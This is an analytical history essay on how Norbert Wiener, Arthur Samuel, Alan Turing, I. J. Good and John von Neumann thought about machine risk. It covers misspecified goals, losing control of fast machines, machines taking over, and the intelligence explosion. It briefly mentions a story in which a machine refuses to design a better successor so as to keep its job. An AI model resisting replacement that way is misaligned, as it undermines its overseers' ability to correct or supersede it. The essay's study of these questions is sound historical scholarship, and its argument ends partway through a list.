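Wiener began by making the computer seem ordinary. A person who multiplies on paper follows memorized rules, and a person with an abacus does the same with beads. A desk calculator has the rules built in, and an electronic computer differs from it only in speed and complexity. None of these devices replaces real thought, because the steps were already routine when people carried them out. But a computer with sense organs and motors, and with instructions it could change based on its results, could run a factory and learn.

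The best known of the essay's three worries is economic: if employers went on valuing people as the factory system did, there would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Even a future with an excess of mechanical services would not make up for the pain of getting there unless people were both humane and intelligent. On this view, abundance for later generations does not automatically excuse the treatment of the present one.

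Wiener also worried that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He then wishes for his son to return, but the son comes back as a ghost, and the father uses his last wish to send the ghost away. In Wiener's telling, the father is neither greedy nor cruel. His wish goes terribly wrong because he left out something so obvious that he never thought to say it.

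Wiener's last worry was about machines that learn. He wrote that any independence people gave a machine was also "possible defiance of our wishes". He compared such machines to a genie that would not willingly go back into its bottle and might not be friendly. But he ended by writing that people could choose to be humble and live a good life with the help of the machines, or to be arrogant and die.

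### The early 1950s

Wiener was still very gloomy in August 1950, when a Brooklyn newspaper reported that he expected a decade or more of ruin and despair. In the report, which Afflictor reposted, he again said the new tools would take "10 or 20 years to come into their own" and that a war with Russia would speed this up.

Soon afterwards his tone became milder. The best evidence is his paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". The computer scientist Arthur Samuel quoted it in comments for an editor of Wiener's work and dated its views to 1952 (Samuel, 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*). Wiener wrote that if people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production", the age of the machine might be one of the greatest periods of "human prosperity and culture". He also thought that machines were much less complex than people and had no will of their own, and that the dangers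 they posed came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

This is the most hopeful passage in Wiener's writing on automation, but its hope depends on people coming before production. He had set roughly the same condition in *Cybernetics*, when he asked for a society based on something other than buying and selling. His estimate of the machines, however, had changed. An earlier draft of Samuel's comments quotes Wiener as denying that people were "in sight of a new era" in which machines would turn speech into writing, translate languages and do the work of file clerks and librarians without human help. He was therefore most optimistic about outcomes around the time he played down what machines could do.

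A few years after *Cybernetics* appeared, TIME's *Come the Revolution* described Wiener as a former "longhair" whom hardheaded businessmen now listened to, and reported that he had been guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. The later edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* called the new industrial revolution a two-edged sword, but added a passage about hopeful signs that had appeared since the first edition.

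The revision is not a perfect guide to his mood, however. Heims found the 1954 edition more philosophical and less political than the original, which Wiener had said he was devoting to a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". Wiener ended the 1950 edition by attacking American capitalists, the FBI and congressional committees, and by complaining that Americans worshipped "know-how" at the expense of "know-what", or knowing what their purposes should be. The revision dropped most of this attack. Heims thought a publisher would naturally prefer a different focus at the height of McCarthyism, and that Wiener, busy with other projects, took little interest in the revision. But Wiener also added the hopeful signs, which are harder to explain as caution than a cut would be.

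### Prostheses and the last book

In *Cybernetics* Wiener had advised his colleagues to work in fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. He followed this advice himself, working with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on problems in biology and with engineers and doctors on devices to replace a lost sense. In the mid-1950s he was studying brain waves and sensory prostheses. The prostheses were literally artificial organs, close to what Butler had in mind when he called machines extra limbs.

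A sensory prosthesis relies on some of the same ideas as an automatic factory. Both collect signals from the outside world and turn them into a form that something else can act on. Wiener cannot have thought that the ideas themselves were harmful, or he would not have spent years using them to help disabled people. But others could still use them differently, and Heims observed that many people learned only the technical side of cybernetics and used it for purposes that Wiener abhorred.

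By the 1960s Wiener thought the dangers he had warned about had become real. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had described "have risen well above the horizon". In the opening pages of his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he said that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". He developed the book from lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris, according to The Marginalian (2019), and it won a National Book Award after his death.

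Much of Wiener's last book extends "The Machine Age", which he had never managed to publish. Instead of the monkey's paw he had used earlier, he told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who doesn't know how to stop a magic broom from fetching water. He argued that human weakness had until then protected people from the full effects of their folly, and that automation would greatly increase the penalties for "errors of foresight". He still did not tell people to give up the machines. He applied his old objection to simple faith in progress to robots, saying that the future would be a demanding struggle and not "a comfortable hammock".

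### Did he become more pessimistic?

Samuel believed that Wiener had gone from being hopeful to being obsessed with danger. He contrasted Wiener's hopeful paper of the early 1950s with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener's 1960 article in Science. The change is obvious if one reads only those two texts.

The idea that Wiener began hopeful and grew darker is much less convincing in light of his earlier texts. He wrote of a very slight hope in 1947 and of unmitigated cruelty in 1949, and he predicted ruin and despair in 1950. Nothing in *God and Golem, Inc.* is clearly darker than these statements. The hopeful paper came after them, so it looks more like a temporary change in outlook than a starting point. Samuel could not easily have read "The Machine Age", which was still in the MIT archives, but he could have read the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which had been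 in print for more than thirty years.

Wiener's emphasis did change, from mainly jobs and power in the late 1940s to giving more attention to machines that learn by 1960. He had already seen the problem of learning machines in 1949, but he seems to have set it aside for a few years when he thought machines were too simple for it to matter. He also came to describe the dangers as present, rather than ten or twenty years away. That change would make him sound more alarmed even if his beliefs had not changed.

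### Did he distrust the owners more than the machines?

There is a lot of evidence that Wiener believed in technological progress. The 1947 letter is about militarists and the letter to Reuther is about employers, and Wiener was willing to help a union build the same machine that he would not build for a corporation. In *Cybernetics* he said that power was always concentrated in the hands of the most unscrupulous. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he complained that industrialists wanted government to stay out of every new technology so that entrepreneurs could do as they liked with it. In a chapter on secrecy and patents, he argued that treating information as something to buy and sell led Americans to misunderstand it.

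"Progress and Entropy" gives a reason why scientists in particular should be wary of unprincipled people in war and politics. Wiener distinguished two kinds of devil. The Manichaean devil is a cunning opponent who bluffs and changes his tactics when someone sees through them. The Augustinian devil is only disorder and ignorance, and a problem stays understood once a scientist has understood it. Wiener saw nature as an Augustinian devil. He thought that spending their careers against an opponent that never cheats made scientists easy to dupe.

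Heims reads Wiener largely in this way. He says the question to ask about a machine is who benefits from it, and he treats Wiener's humane social philosophy as separate from cybernetics and something people could accept or discard. The historian Peter Galison sees the two as less separate. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), he argues that Wiener's wartime work treated the enemy pilot as a kind of self-correcting machine, and that cybernetics then extended this picture to people in general. If Galison is right, better owners would not have been enough, because the theory already contained a military view of people. But an idea's origin does not determine its later use, and Wiener used the same theory to argue that people, unlike ants, should not spend their lives doing one thing.

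In "The Machine Age", Wiener also distrusted the machines themselves, not only their owners. A learning machine could act against the wishes of a union as easily as those of a corporation. The journalist Doug Hill argues in Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) that Wiener's central concern was uncertainty, the subject of a paper he wrote at age ten called "The Theory of Ignorance". On this account, a technology can go wrong even when responsible engineers are in charge, because nobody can foresee everything it will do. A biographical article in Technology and Society goes further, saying that self-programming machines were what he "worried about most". That is hard to reconcile with his letters from the 1940s, which hardly mention such machines, but it fits his later work better.

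The monkey's paw does not support either side very well. The father is neither a militarist nor a profiteer, and the paw does not want anything. Wiener thought that most people, given enough power to get what they asked for, would use it stupidly more often than intelligently, and he did not exempt scientists or trade unionists. Changing the owner of an automatic factory would help with wages and profits, but it would not ensure that the new owner asked the machine for the right thing.

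## Why did Wiener warn against haste, and why did Arthur Samuel disagree?

In 1960 Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine they were still able to switch off, because they might not find out in time that they needed to. He thought scientists were in a similar position with science as a whole, so he warned against putting its results to use as fast as possible. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, replied that a machine has no will and only carries out the intentions of its programmer. Much of what the two men said is compatible.

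Wiener first made the argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and published it in Science the following May as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He began by urging readers to reject completely the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People often took this to mean that they could interfere with a machine at any time, and many had used it to dismiss Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Wiener answered that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, while the new ones also did some thinking and communicating.

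### The checkers program

Samuel worked for IBM, where he had written a program that got better at checkers (draughts) by playing it. The program could not work out the perfect game, because a player can consider every possible continuation in tic-tac-toe, but a game of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ choices, according to the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Wiener also doubted that perfect play was always the best policy against an opponent with ordinary human limits. Admiral Nelson, for example, could be bold because he knew how inexperienced the continental navies were.

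The simplest checkers program scores each legal move. It measures the move's effect on things like the number of pieces, their mobility and the squares they command, multiplies each effect by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then plays the move with the highest total. Anyone who finds a trick that beats this program can use it forever. A learning program also keeps a record of past games, and from time to time it changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the winning games.

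In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave the example of a game-playing program that might weight command, mobility and pieces at 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move gains a unit of command, while another gains two units of mobility and wins a piece. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the moves score 9 and 12, so the program chooses the second. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, they score 10 and 8, so it chooses the first. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights, but he did not choose the new weights or the new move.

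After 10 to 20 hours of play, programs of this kind were clearly better at checkers than the people who wrote them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because they kept using the same strategy even when the board was nearly empty. Wiener concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

This conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Samuel had lost some games of checkers, but he could still turn the computer off, and the program could do nothing except play checkers. Wiener later wrote that Samuel was no expert to begin with, and that after some instruction and practice he could defeat his own program. (Burck reported in October 1964 that it consistently beat him, so perhaps it had improved again.) But Wiener needed only one example of a program doing something better than its programmer could, and the checkers program was one.

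### Knowing when to stop a machine

Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build. But he worried that the machine might finish its task long before they understood it, which might take years or even generations. A machine could therefore be dangerous simply because it was too fast for people, even if it was no more intelligent than they were, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver has time to react.

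Wiener compared the problem to a disease called locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may work perfectly well, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, someone in charge of a fast machine could have a working off switch but lack the information he needs to know that he should use it.

Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which goes on making bottles whether or not anyone wants to buy them. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, his stock of unsalable bottles may have bankrupted him. The factory has worked as programmed, but the program maximized output rather than the profit the owner wanted.

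A real owner would probably look in the warehouse sooner than that, and bottles pile up slowly enough for someone to notice. The example is therefore a better warning about badly stated purposes than about speed.

Wiener combined the two dangers when he wrote about nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would be used to decide when to press the button. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it properly would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games whose rules defined victory. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win under the rules while the country was destroyed. Wiener wrote that when an action was this fast and irrevocable, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they had given the machine was the one they really wanted, and not "a colorful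 imitation of it".

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", since a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. As machines became more capable, he thought, the takeover Butler had described came nearer. This argument is weaker than the one about the bottle factory, because a slave has wishes before anyone buys him, and Wiener had not shown that a machine would have any. The comparison also made it easy to think he believed machines had wills.

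### The argument against rushing ahead

Modern readers tend to focus on the more dramatic passages in Wiener's paper. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how closely the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice resemble later discussions of AI risk. Readers rarely quote the closing section, "Time Scales", where Wiener's view of scientific progress is clearest.

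Wiener thought people and fast machines worked badly together because they operated on different time scales. He saw the same problem when the person is the faster one, as a scientist is compared with science. He described science as a process of control and communication through which people gradually come to understand and control matter, and in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of what he contributes to. He may believe that his work serves human ends, but he would have to keep checking this, and he can do so only in part. His position is similar to that of the bottle factory's owner, except that he may die before any bad results appear.

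Wiener drew a modest conclusion from this. He did not question the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denied that it could always justify the "naive assumption" that things will go better "the faster we rush ahead to employ the new powers for action". The word "always" leaves room for cases in which speed is right, and "employ" means that he objected to haste in using discoveries rather than in making them.

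Wiener asked people to use the full strength of their imagination to work out where the new techniques might lead. He did not propose a halt, name a technology to give up, or say how much more slowly to go. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he said that studying automata was legitimate curiosity and that setting fixed limits to curiosity stultified human intelligence. He was much harsher about people he called gadget worshippers, who liked machines because machines never talked back. Some of them hoped to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device.

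The same book gives a better idea of what he wanted in practice. He would have hated to ride in the first trial of an automatically controlled car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He thought the best hope for machine translation, at least at first, was to have an expert translator correct and teach the machine. He had less faith in failsafe devices, such as a pump designed to empty itself rather than explode when it breaks down, because they were useful only against dangers that somebody had already recognised.

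In the closing section of the article, Wiener argued that scientists can see only a little way ahead, yet he asked them to look ahead. He admitted that doing so was "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable". A better reason to avoid haste is that it leaves less time to notice mistakes that nobody foresaw, and Wiener came close to saying this in his last book. He wrote that people usually look ahead to a certain point and then think again as new difficulties arise, but the designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee every step. Wiener did not explain what a careful scientist or country should do if others went ahead anyway, although in the 1940s he had expected them to.

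### Samuel's answer

Samuel replied in Science on 16 September 1960. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which is sceptical of Wiener, describes the reply as part of the industry's resistance to his alarming predictions. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, but he also knew the checkers program better than anyone, and his argument does not depend on who employed him.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passages. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, except when it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people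 are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel was nevertheless very optimistic about what computers would do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. Two years later, Burck reported Samuel's forecast that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. Samuel also expected people to write programs that modified their own rules, programmed other machines, and even designed and built more powerful ones. This did not alarm him, because people would first have to show the machines how to do it. They would need to understand more themselves to do that, so they would stay on top.

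Samuel explained his own defeats at checkers in a similar way. He attributed them to the program's perfect memory and its ability to carry out in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, not to any general superiority. He meant this to be reassuring, but it supports Wiener's point about time, because if an analysis would take a person years, nobody can check it before the machine acts on it.

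Samuel allowed one possible exception to his argument, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, mainly because nobody knew enough about how the brain was connected. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That figure appears to be badly wrong. At those prices, Burck's own numbers, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give about $10.5 billion. Even 10,000 connections per cell would bring the total to only about $1 trillion, so the brain's unknown wiring was a much better reason for doubt than the cost.

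### Fortune's three fears

Burck thought people mainly feared that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that people felt inferior, and that people would let them make decisions that people ought to make themselves. He quickly dismissed the fear of unemployment because he expected computers to keep the American economy growing.

Burck relied heavily on Samuel on the question of intelligence, but reported that other researchers expected much more of computers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology thought a program would one day do practically everything a brain could. They also held that people were no more and no less determinate than computers, which was close to the view Samuel had treated as absurd. Simon still stood by his 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

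The fear that people would hand over their decisions to machines was closest to Wiener's argument. Burck quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who said that a computer pursues the problem it has been given and ignores everything else, while human beings always have several motives at once. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even when something unexpected happens, but a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. If machines really thought like people, Neisser said, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". Samuel found it reassuring that machines had no will of their own, but Neisser thought their lack of human motives made it dangerous to let them decide social or military questions.

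Burck also described a recent article in Science by David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur L. Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They described a computer that plots the route of a new highway from physical measurements and ignores how ugly the result will be. They also worried that military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to make a judgment. They called the development of computers inevitable and, like Wiener, did not ask anyone to stop it. They wanted people to "be sure we know what we are doing".

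Burck called these warnings one-sided, although he thought that only fools would ignore them. He took the warnings themselves as a sign that people would listen. He also expected competition to punish any company that let a machine do its thinking. This is a reasonable answer to the bottle factory example, because other owners can learn from a bankruptcy, but there may be no survivors to learn from a nuclear war. And Butler's professor had argued that competition itself made people depend on machines. Burck concluded that people could no more shelve the computer than the steam engine, and he expected them to make the most of it.

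### Where the two men really disagreed

Much of the argument between Wiener and Samuel was about what it means to put something into a machine. Someone who writes a program to find the millionth prime number puts in everything that determines the answer without knowing the answer. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener granted that the designer had "in one sense" built in all the unexpected intelligence of the checkers program, but he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

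Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions fits the bottle factory well. The owner asks for maximum production, and the program derives from this a subsidiary intention to keep making bottles when the warehouse is full. As Samuel said, the intention comes from the owner's instructions and the programmer's rules, but it still bankrupts the owner. A machine can therefore pursue a badly stated purpose without having a will. Samuel's reply is a much stronger objection to the comparison with slaves, which makes little sense unless the machine wants something for itself.

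Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether human understanding would keep up with machines. Samuel believed that teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine would have. Wiener believed that machines could surpass the people who made them. Samuel's checkers program supports Wiener's view, because Samuel knew how to make it learn without knowing enough about checkers to beat it. Samuel's view was more plausible for programs in which people wrote out every rule.

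They also disagreed about how things would turn out. In comments from March 1981, Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He regretted that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done much good. In a draft passage from the same month, Samuel (1981) complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is unfair to Wiener's 1960 article, in which the owner of the bottle factory makes the mistake and the machine only does as he asked.

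Samuel was right that two decades of experience had been much better than Wiener feared. But he noted that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized", so experience had hardly tested Wiener's fears about it. The absence of a nuclear war does not show that the risk was small, and caution may have helped to prevent one. The claim that machines have no will does not answer Wiener's case against haste, because people could still have too little time to correct a mistake. In his drafts Samuel conceded that recent advances in computing would have greatly increased Wiener's worries. He meant this as a comment on Wiener's obsession, but by Wiener's argument the added worry would have been reasonable, because faster and more complex machines are harder to understand in time.

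## Why did Turing, Good and von Neumann foresee danger without opposing the technology?

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and John von Neumann foresaw dangers at least as great as those Wiener described, but none of them asked anyone to slow down. Turing expected machines to take control one day, but he was mainly arguing about whether a machine could think, and he never discussed whether anyone should build one. Good believed people needed extremely intelligent machines to survive, though he changed his mind in old age. Von Neumann thought banning dangerous technology could not work. All three were mathematicians who had helped design or use the first computers.

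### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing gave two BBC radio talks on thinking machines in 1951. One was for The '51 Society, a discussion programme made in Manchester, in which a panel argued with a guest after his talk. According to the introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, the regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Max Newman. The other talk was broadcast on 15 May in a series on computers that also featured Hartree and Wilkes. Turing's mother recalled, according to the introduction to *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, that he missed the first broadcast but "pluck[ed] up courage" to listen to the repeat in July.

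Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* is mostly about how a machine might learn. He suggested entrusting the machine to a schoolmaster who knew nothing about its workings and had two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would keep a record of its experiences. To make a choice, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and how well that had turned out, and it would also use a tape of random digits. Turing thought an experimenter could partly control how the machine developed by fixing some of these digits, but he wanted this control for experiments, not for safety.

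Turing discussed the consequences only in the last paragraph of his talk, where he asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible. He expected great opposition, unless people had become much more tolerant since Galileo's time. Intellectuals would be afraid of losing their jobs, but he thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

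Turing adopted Butler's prediction at the end of the talk but did not mention that the Erewhonians responded to it by destroying their machines. His joke about intellectuals also makes it hard to tell how much the prospect bothered him. He used the same light tone to tell people worried about their jobs that they had something much bigger to worry about.

Turing was more serious in his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he answered the objection that Samuel would make to Wiener nine years later. He agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, and that anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he did not find this reassuring. People, he said, need not know what their orders will lead to, any more than they need to understand germination to plant a seed.

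If a machine could think, Turing said, it might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which nobody worries about because their intelligence has hardly increased in the time we have lived with them. The "new danger" was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and he thought it could certainly cause anxiety. He noted that speakers on this subject usually offered a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could imitate, but said he could not do the same.

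Turing gave the thousand years as an outer limit, so it doesn't conflict with his prediction that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. A machine that can pass for a person is also not necessarily cleverer than one. He thought that imitating a brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and he admitted that nobody knew how to program it.

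Turing did not suggest doing anything about the danger, and the way he classified it in his talk helps explain why. He listed it among the "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, meaning reasons for disliking the idea that have no bearing on whether it is true. He was right that a frightening possibility may still be real. But danger is a rational reason not to build something, and he did not consider it as one.

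Turing hoped for only one restraint, that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He put thinking machines in a different category because he thought trying to make one would help people learn how they themselves think. This was a good reason to do the research, but he never weighed it against the danger.

### Good's explosion

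Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where they played chess and talked about intelligent machines. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat calls Good Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. Good later became a professor of statistics in Virginia.

Good first described the danger very briefly, near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The paper mainly assessed the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make machines form concepts for themselves. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, within a range of roughly 13 to 30. Once someone had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would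 hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. This might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

In his next paragraph, Good wrote that an artificial brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, people would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore considered more research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

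Wiener also wanted people to have more time, but he thought they should get it by using discoveries less hastily. Good's method would work only if the simulations produced moderately useful machines well before anyone could build an extremely good one. If researchers mostly learned from the simulations how to build the extremely good one, the explosion would come sooner. Good did not discuss this possibility.

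He was more playful in an essay of 1962. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there people could probably reach a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and then that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. Medicine, among other pressing problems, would then "make giant strides every month". (An editor of the anthology added that psychical research might still prove too hard.)

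Good expected the machines to cause problems too. They would eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and design efficient robots, which would cause unemployment. He thought that "properly 'motivated'" machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so to make up for the problems their existence had caused. He also addressed the objection that machines cannot be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might have feelings.

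Good also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He was obviously enjoying himself, but he did present the merger as a possible route to world government. The machines would decide this without asking either country, which is roughly what Turing meant by machines taking control, but Good counted it as an advantage.

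### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The intelligence explosion argument comes a few pages later, in a passage that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. It has the following steps:

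1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

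The third step is fairly secure. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless no better machine is possible. The fourth step holds only if the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), however many machines follow. An explosion also requires the improvements to come quickly, and even a clever designer may have to wait for parts and experiments.

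Good argued that if someone could build a machine with human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He was replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good's argument makes an intelligence explosion more plausible, but it is a guess about costs, so "unquestionably" is too strong a word for a conclusion based on it.

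Barrat complains that people who quote the passage often leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He takes the condition to mean that people will have to learn from the machine itself how to control it. This reading raises a serious difficulty, because people could rely on the machine's advice only if it were already docile. Good had said in 1959 that people should give machines the aim of serving human beings, but neither passage explains how to do it. Good did consider a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Its selfishness didn't worry him, since the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

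### A million Keyneses

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he tried to estimate what it would be worth. He started from a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought the machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times Keynes's worth, or £100,000 trillion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million, to build it.

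On these figures, the cost is a billionth of the value, so even a minute chance of success would justify the expense. But that holds only if failure would lose nothing but the money, and Good had just said that the value might be negative. If the machine could do as much harm as good, it is worth building only if it is more likely to turn out well than badly. If the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit, the chance of a good outcome must be above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. Good believed in making decisions by weighing probabilities against values, so it is surprising that he did not do this calculation.

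Good's opening sentence may explain why. If people will probably not survive without the machine, they have less to lose, so even a rather dangerous machine could be worth building. The argument therefore depends on how likely people were to survive without it. Good gave no figure for this and went straight on to the design of the machine.

Good wrote that the machines might be able to solve the social problems they created, as well as those created by "microbes and men". The 1962 essay suggests that these included disease, poor political and economic decisions, and conflict between America and Russia. Barrat lists the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. He also thinks that Good had seen computing machines help save the world from the Nazis and hoped they could save it again. This is plausible, but it is Barrat's inference, and he admits that the link between Bletchley Park and the intelligence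 explosion is indirect. In a 1996 interview, Good said that studying artificial neural networks had prompted the paper.

In 1965 Good argued for building the machine early, telling readers that their survival depended on it. He would have had no need to argue this if he had thought its early arrival was inevitable, so he was not a technological determinist. He hoped that by about 1980 the achievements of people and computers working closely together would attract large grants.

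### Survival or extinction

After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Virginia to find out how Good had come up with the idea of the intelligence explosion. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about it. She said she would have to look through Good's papers before she could tell him more.

The papers included a short autobiography that Good had written in the third person in 1998, which Barrat quotes in his book *Our Final Invention*. Good recalled the opening sentence of his paper, which he had written during the Cold War, and now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

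By 1998 Good still expected machines to surpass people, and apparently still expected an intelligence explosion, but he no longer expected people to control the machines. He thought rivalry between countries would keep anyone from stopping, whereas in 1962 he had joked that the rivalry between America and Russia might end with their machines joining together.

This note is much more deterministic than anything in his early papers, but he still did not propose a ban. He had in effect opposed restraint when he thought the machines would save people, and by the time he suspected they would not, he thought restraint was hopeless. The note is brief and does not show when he changed his mind or how confident he was.

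### Von Neumann's essay on technology

Von Neumann concluded in 1955 that international competition would defeat attempts to ban dangerous technology. He had helped to invent the modern computer and game theory, and had designed a machine that played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb. He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when Fortune published his *Can we survive technology?* that year. The essay was part of "The Fabulous Future", a series for which the magazine had asked prominent people to describe America in 1980. The Free Press describes the series as mostly cheerful and his contribution as the exception. Fortune called his outlook "constructive pessimism".

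Von Neumann's essay is about technology in general and does not mention machines taking over. He discussed computers as part of automation, alongside nuclear energy, faster communications and control of the climate. He reported that machines with as many as 10,000 vacuum tubes were running for long periods with only a few errors per day or week, and he had no doubt that people would use them for industrial control and economic planning.

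Von Neumann thought the earth's limited size caused the crisis. Industry had made everything faster, but human reaction times and habits had not changed, so people had mostly used the extra speed to operate over larger areas rather than to finish sooner. They could cope with the tensions that technology created as long as they could keep expanding, but now they were running out of room. (Wiener had made a similar point with the Mad Hatter's tea party.) Von Neumann warned that existing countries would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan Island would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

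Von Neumann's most original example was changing the climate. He thought that spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter on ice could melt it, and that changing the climate in such ways would take about as much investment as building the railways had. The same knowledge would be useful for weather forecasting, farming and "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". He believed that, in general, the more useful a powerful technology could be, the more it could also destabilise the world, so the danger did not come from just a few particularly nasty inventions. Fabius Maximus' blog post *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints most of the essay, including the passage on climate, with comments.

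Von Neumann therefore rejected prohibition as a "pseudosolution", for several reasons:

- The parts of science and technology are so intertwined that in the long run nobody could suppress one of them without ending all technological progress.
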